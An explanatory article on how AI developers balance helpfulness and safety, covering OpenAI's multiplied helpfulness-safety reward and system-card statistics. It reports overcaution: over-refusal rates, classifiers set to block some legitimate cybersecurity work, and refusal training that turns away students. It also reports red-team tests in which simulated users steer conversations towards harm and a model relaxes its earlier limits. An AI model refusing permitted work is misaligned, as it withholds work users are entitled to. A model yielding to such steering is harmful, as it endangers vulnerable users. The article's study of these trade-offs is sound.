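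The problem is worst for *dual-use* requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A virology question may come from a student or from someone planning an attack. If a model can only comply or refuse, its developer has to turn away the student or risk helping the attacker. A general explanation might serve the student well without giving the attacker anything useful.

OpenAI changed its policy on crime. Previously, a model had to refuse if the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy treats an answer as unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, a model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work, but may not give a usable procedure. However, if a user states a clear intention to cause harm, such as blowing up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise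 allow.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

In the first of two training stages, a reasoning model answers prompts that include the relevant safety policy. OpenAI then uses the model's reasoning and answers as fine-tuning examples, without showing the policy again. The examples teach full answers, safe partial answers, and refusals that include an explanation and alternatives.

Reinforcement learning then uses two reward models, each of which gives a score between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

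$$r = h \times s.$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that follows the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation, with values in between for minor or borderline ones. The helpfulness score $h$ can be high if the answer does what the user asked or if it helps indirectly, for example by explaining a risk or suggesting a lawful way to reach the same goal.

With invented scores, four answers to the pyrotechnics request might compare as follows.

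| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specification | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification with some details removed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General principles and where to find professional guidance | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The general answer wins because it is as safe as the refusal and much more useful. Training that rewards a model only for correctly complying or refusing would never favour it. Such training would favour the full specification if the developer classed the request as harmless, and the refusal if not. A rater comparing only those two answers has to choose between helpfulness and safety, but a partial answer like the general one avoids that choice.

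Unlike a weighted sum, a product never lets helpfulness make up for a severe violation, because a safety score of zero makes the whole product zero. Helpfulness can still make up for a minor violation. If the general answer were not available, the specification with some details removed would win with a score of 0.45, against 0.10 for the bare refusal. Rewarding indirect help therefore also protects safety, because the model gains less from a borderline answer when a useful safe one is available.

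GPT-5 behaved as intended on the engineering version of the request. It declined to give specific currents or components, but pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to write a template without numbers. The drawback is that a licensed fireworks technician would have got more information from o3.

### How safe-completions compare with refusal training

In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, but those models differ in many other ways, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the new reward alone.

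A reasoning model judged responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests about crime. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and by 10 on malicious ones.

The judge also rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4. In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point. This is not very surprising, because the rubric gives a bare refusal 1, safety advice 2 and a suitable alternative 3, and the new reward trains the model to add such advice and alternatives.

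Independent reviewers' judgements are stronger evidence, because these reviewers applied their own idea of safety without seeing OpenAI's policy. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about crime.

| Comparison | Model | Judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
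| Released models | o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Reviewers also favoured the safe-completion models when they had to weigh helpfulness and safety together. But on Chatbot Arena, ethical refusals usually lost to the other answer. The two results are compatible if people mainly dislike answers that give them nothing useful.

When the new models gave unsafe answers, those answers tended to be less harmful. Yuan and colleagues tested 620 prompts about biological risks and graded the severity of each unsafe answer. They rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, safe-completions left the rate of unsafe answers to these prompts about the same and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

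### Constitutions, specifications and human preferences

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and Anthropic calls its document a constitution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that the company trained the model to act in line with the constitution's values, and that crowdworkers still choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Its short account of training doesn't explain how their choices affect the reward, or what happens when a crowdworker prefers an answer that conflicts with the constitution.

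In 2025, Anthropic described one way to handle such conflicts. According to Yuan and colleagues, the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported a preference for answers that both complied with policy and were more helpful. If Anthropic applied this strictly, an answer that broke the policy could never be preferred to one that followed it, and the training data, like NVIDIA's safety data for Nemotron 3 Nano, would contain no conflicting pairs.

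OpenAI's Model Spec includes separate principles for teenagers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety policies that set stricter limits for users under 18 on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders. OpenAI trained Astra to apply these limits when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. It also trained the model so that OpenAI can make it more cautious with users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The same answer can therefore be acceptable for one user and unsafe for another, and a label attached only to a prompt and an answer can't record this difference.

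OpenAI still uses the safe completion rate as its main measure of model safety, but it describes Astra's training only in general terms and doesn't say whether the reward multiplies two scores, as GPT-5's did. Yuan and colleagues published the formula for GPT-5's reward but not the data used for its two reward models, so it is unclear whether human rankings shaped the helpfulness score. User feedback did play a part in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew a few months before GPT-5.

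### How often do current models fail?

Anthropic's September 2026 card is the best source of comparable figures, because the company ran the same tests on five recent models. The tests cover sixteen policy areas in seven languages, and they include both harmful prompts and harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Anthropic ran each test through its programming interface (API) with no added instructions, and again with the standing instructions used on claude.ai, its consumer website. Mythos 5 isn't available on claude.ai.

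| Model | Harmless ratio, API | Harmless ratio, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | – | 0.03% | – |

These models refuse very few harmless requests, and those that refuse more aren't consistently safer. Sonnet 5 has the highest over-refusal rate in both settings, but in each, at least one other model has a higher harmless ratio. The instructions on claude.ai have a larger effect than the choice of model. They cut Fable 5.1's harmful answers from 5.3% to 0.5%, while over-refusal rose by only a third of a percentage point. A developer can therefore shift the balance between helpfulness and safety considerably without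 further training.

Partial answers caused many of Fable 5.1's failures. The model often refused the explicit request and then gave related practical details, especially about illegal drugs. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection but described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the answers it counted as harmful discouraged drug use. Anthropic also noted that Opus 5's answers about reducing harm were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should have been. A grader who considers harm reduction appropriate would give both models better scores.

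Long conversations are harder to handle safely. Anthropic also had a model play users who gradually steer the discussion towards harm. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases through the API (with a margin of error of 14 points) and 94% on claude.ai. Reviewers found that it sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation.

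Figures from different system cards are not comparable, so they don't show which company's models are safer. In 2025, Anthropic reported a harmless ratio of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, higher than any of the API figures above, but it has since changed its tests. OpenAI builds its main test from difficult conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and refused fewer harmless ones. Anthropic's figures are also one version old, since it released Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

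The trade-off remains in cybersecurity, where the same technique can defend a system or attack it. In Anthropic's cybersecurity coding tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic relies partly on separate classifiers that block risky exchanges, and it deliberately set them to block some harmless work too. The tests in the table ran without these classifiers, so the 0% over-refusal rate doesn't include legitimate requests that the classifiers would block.
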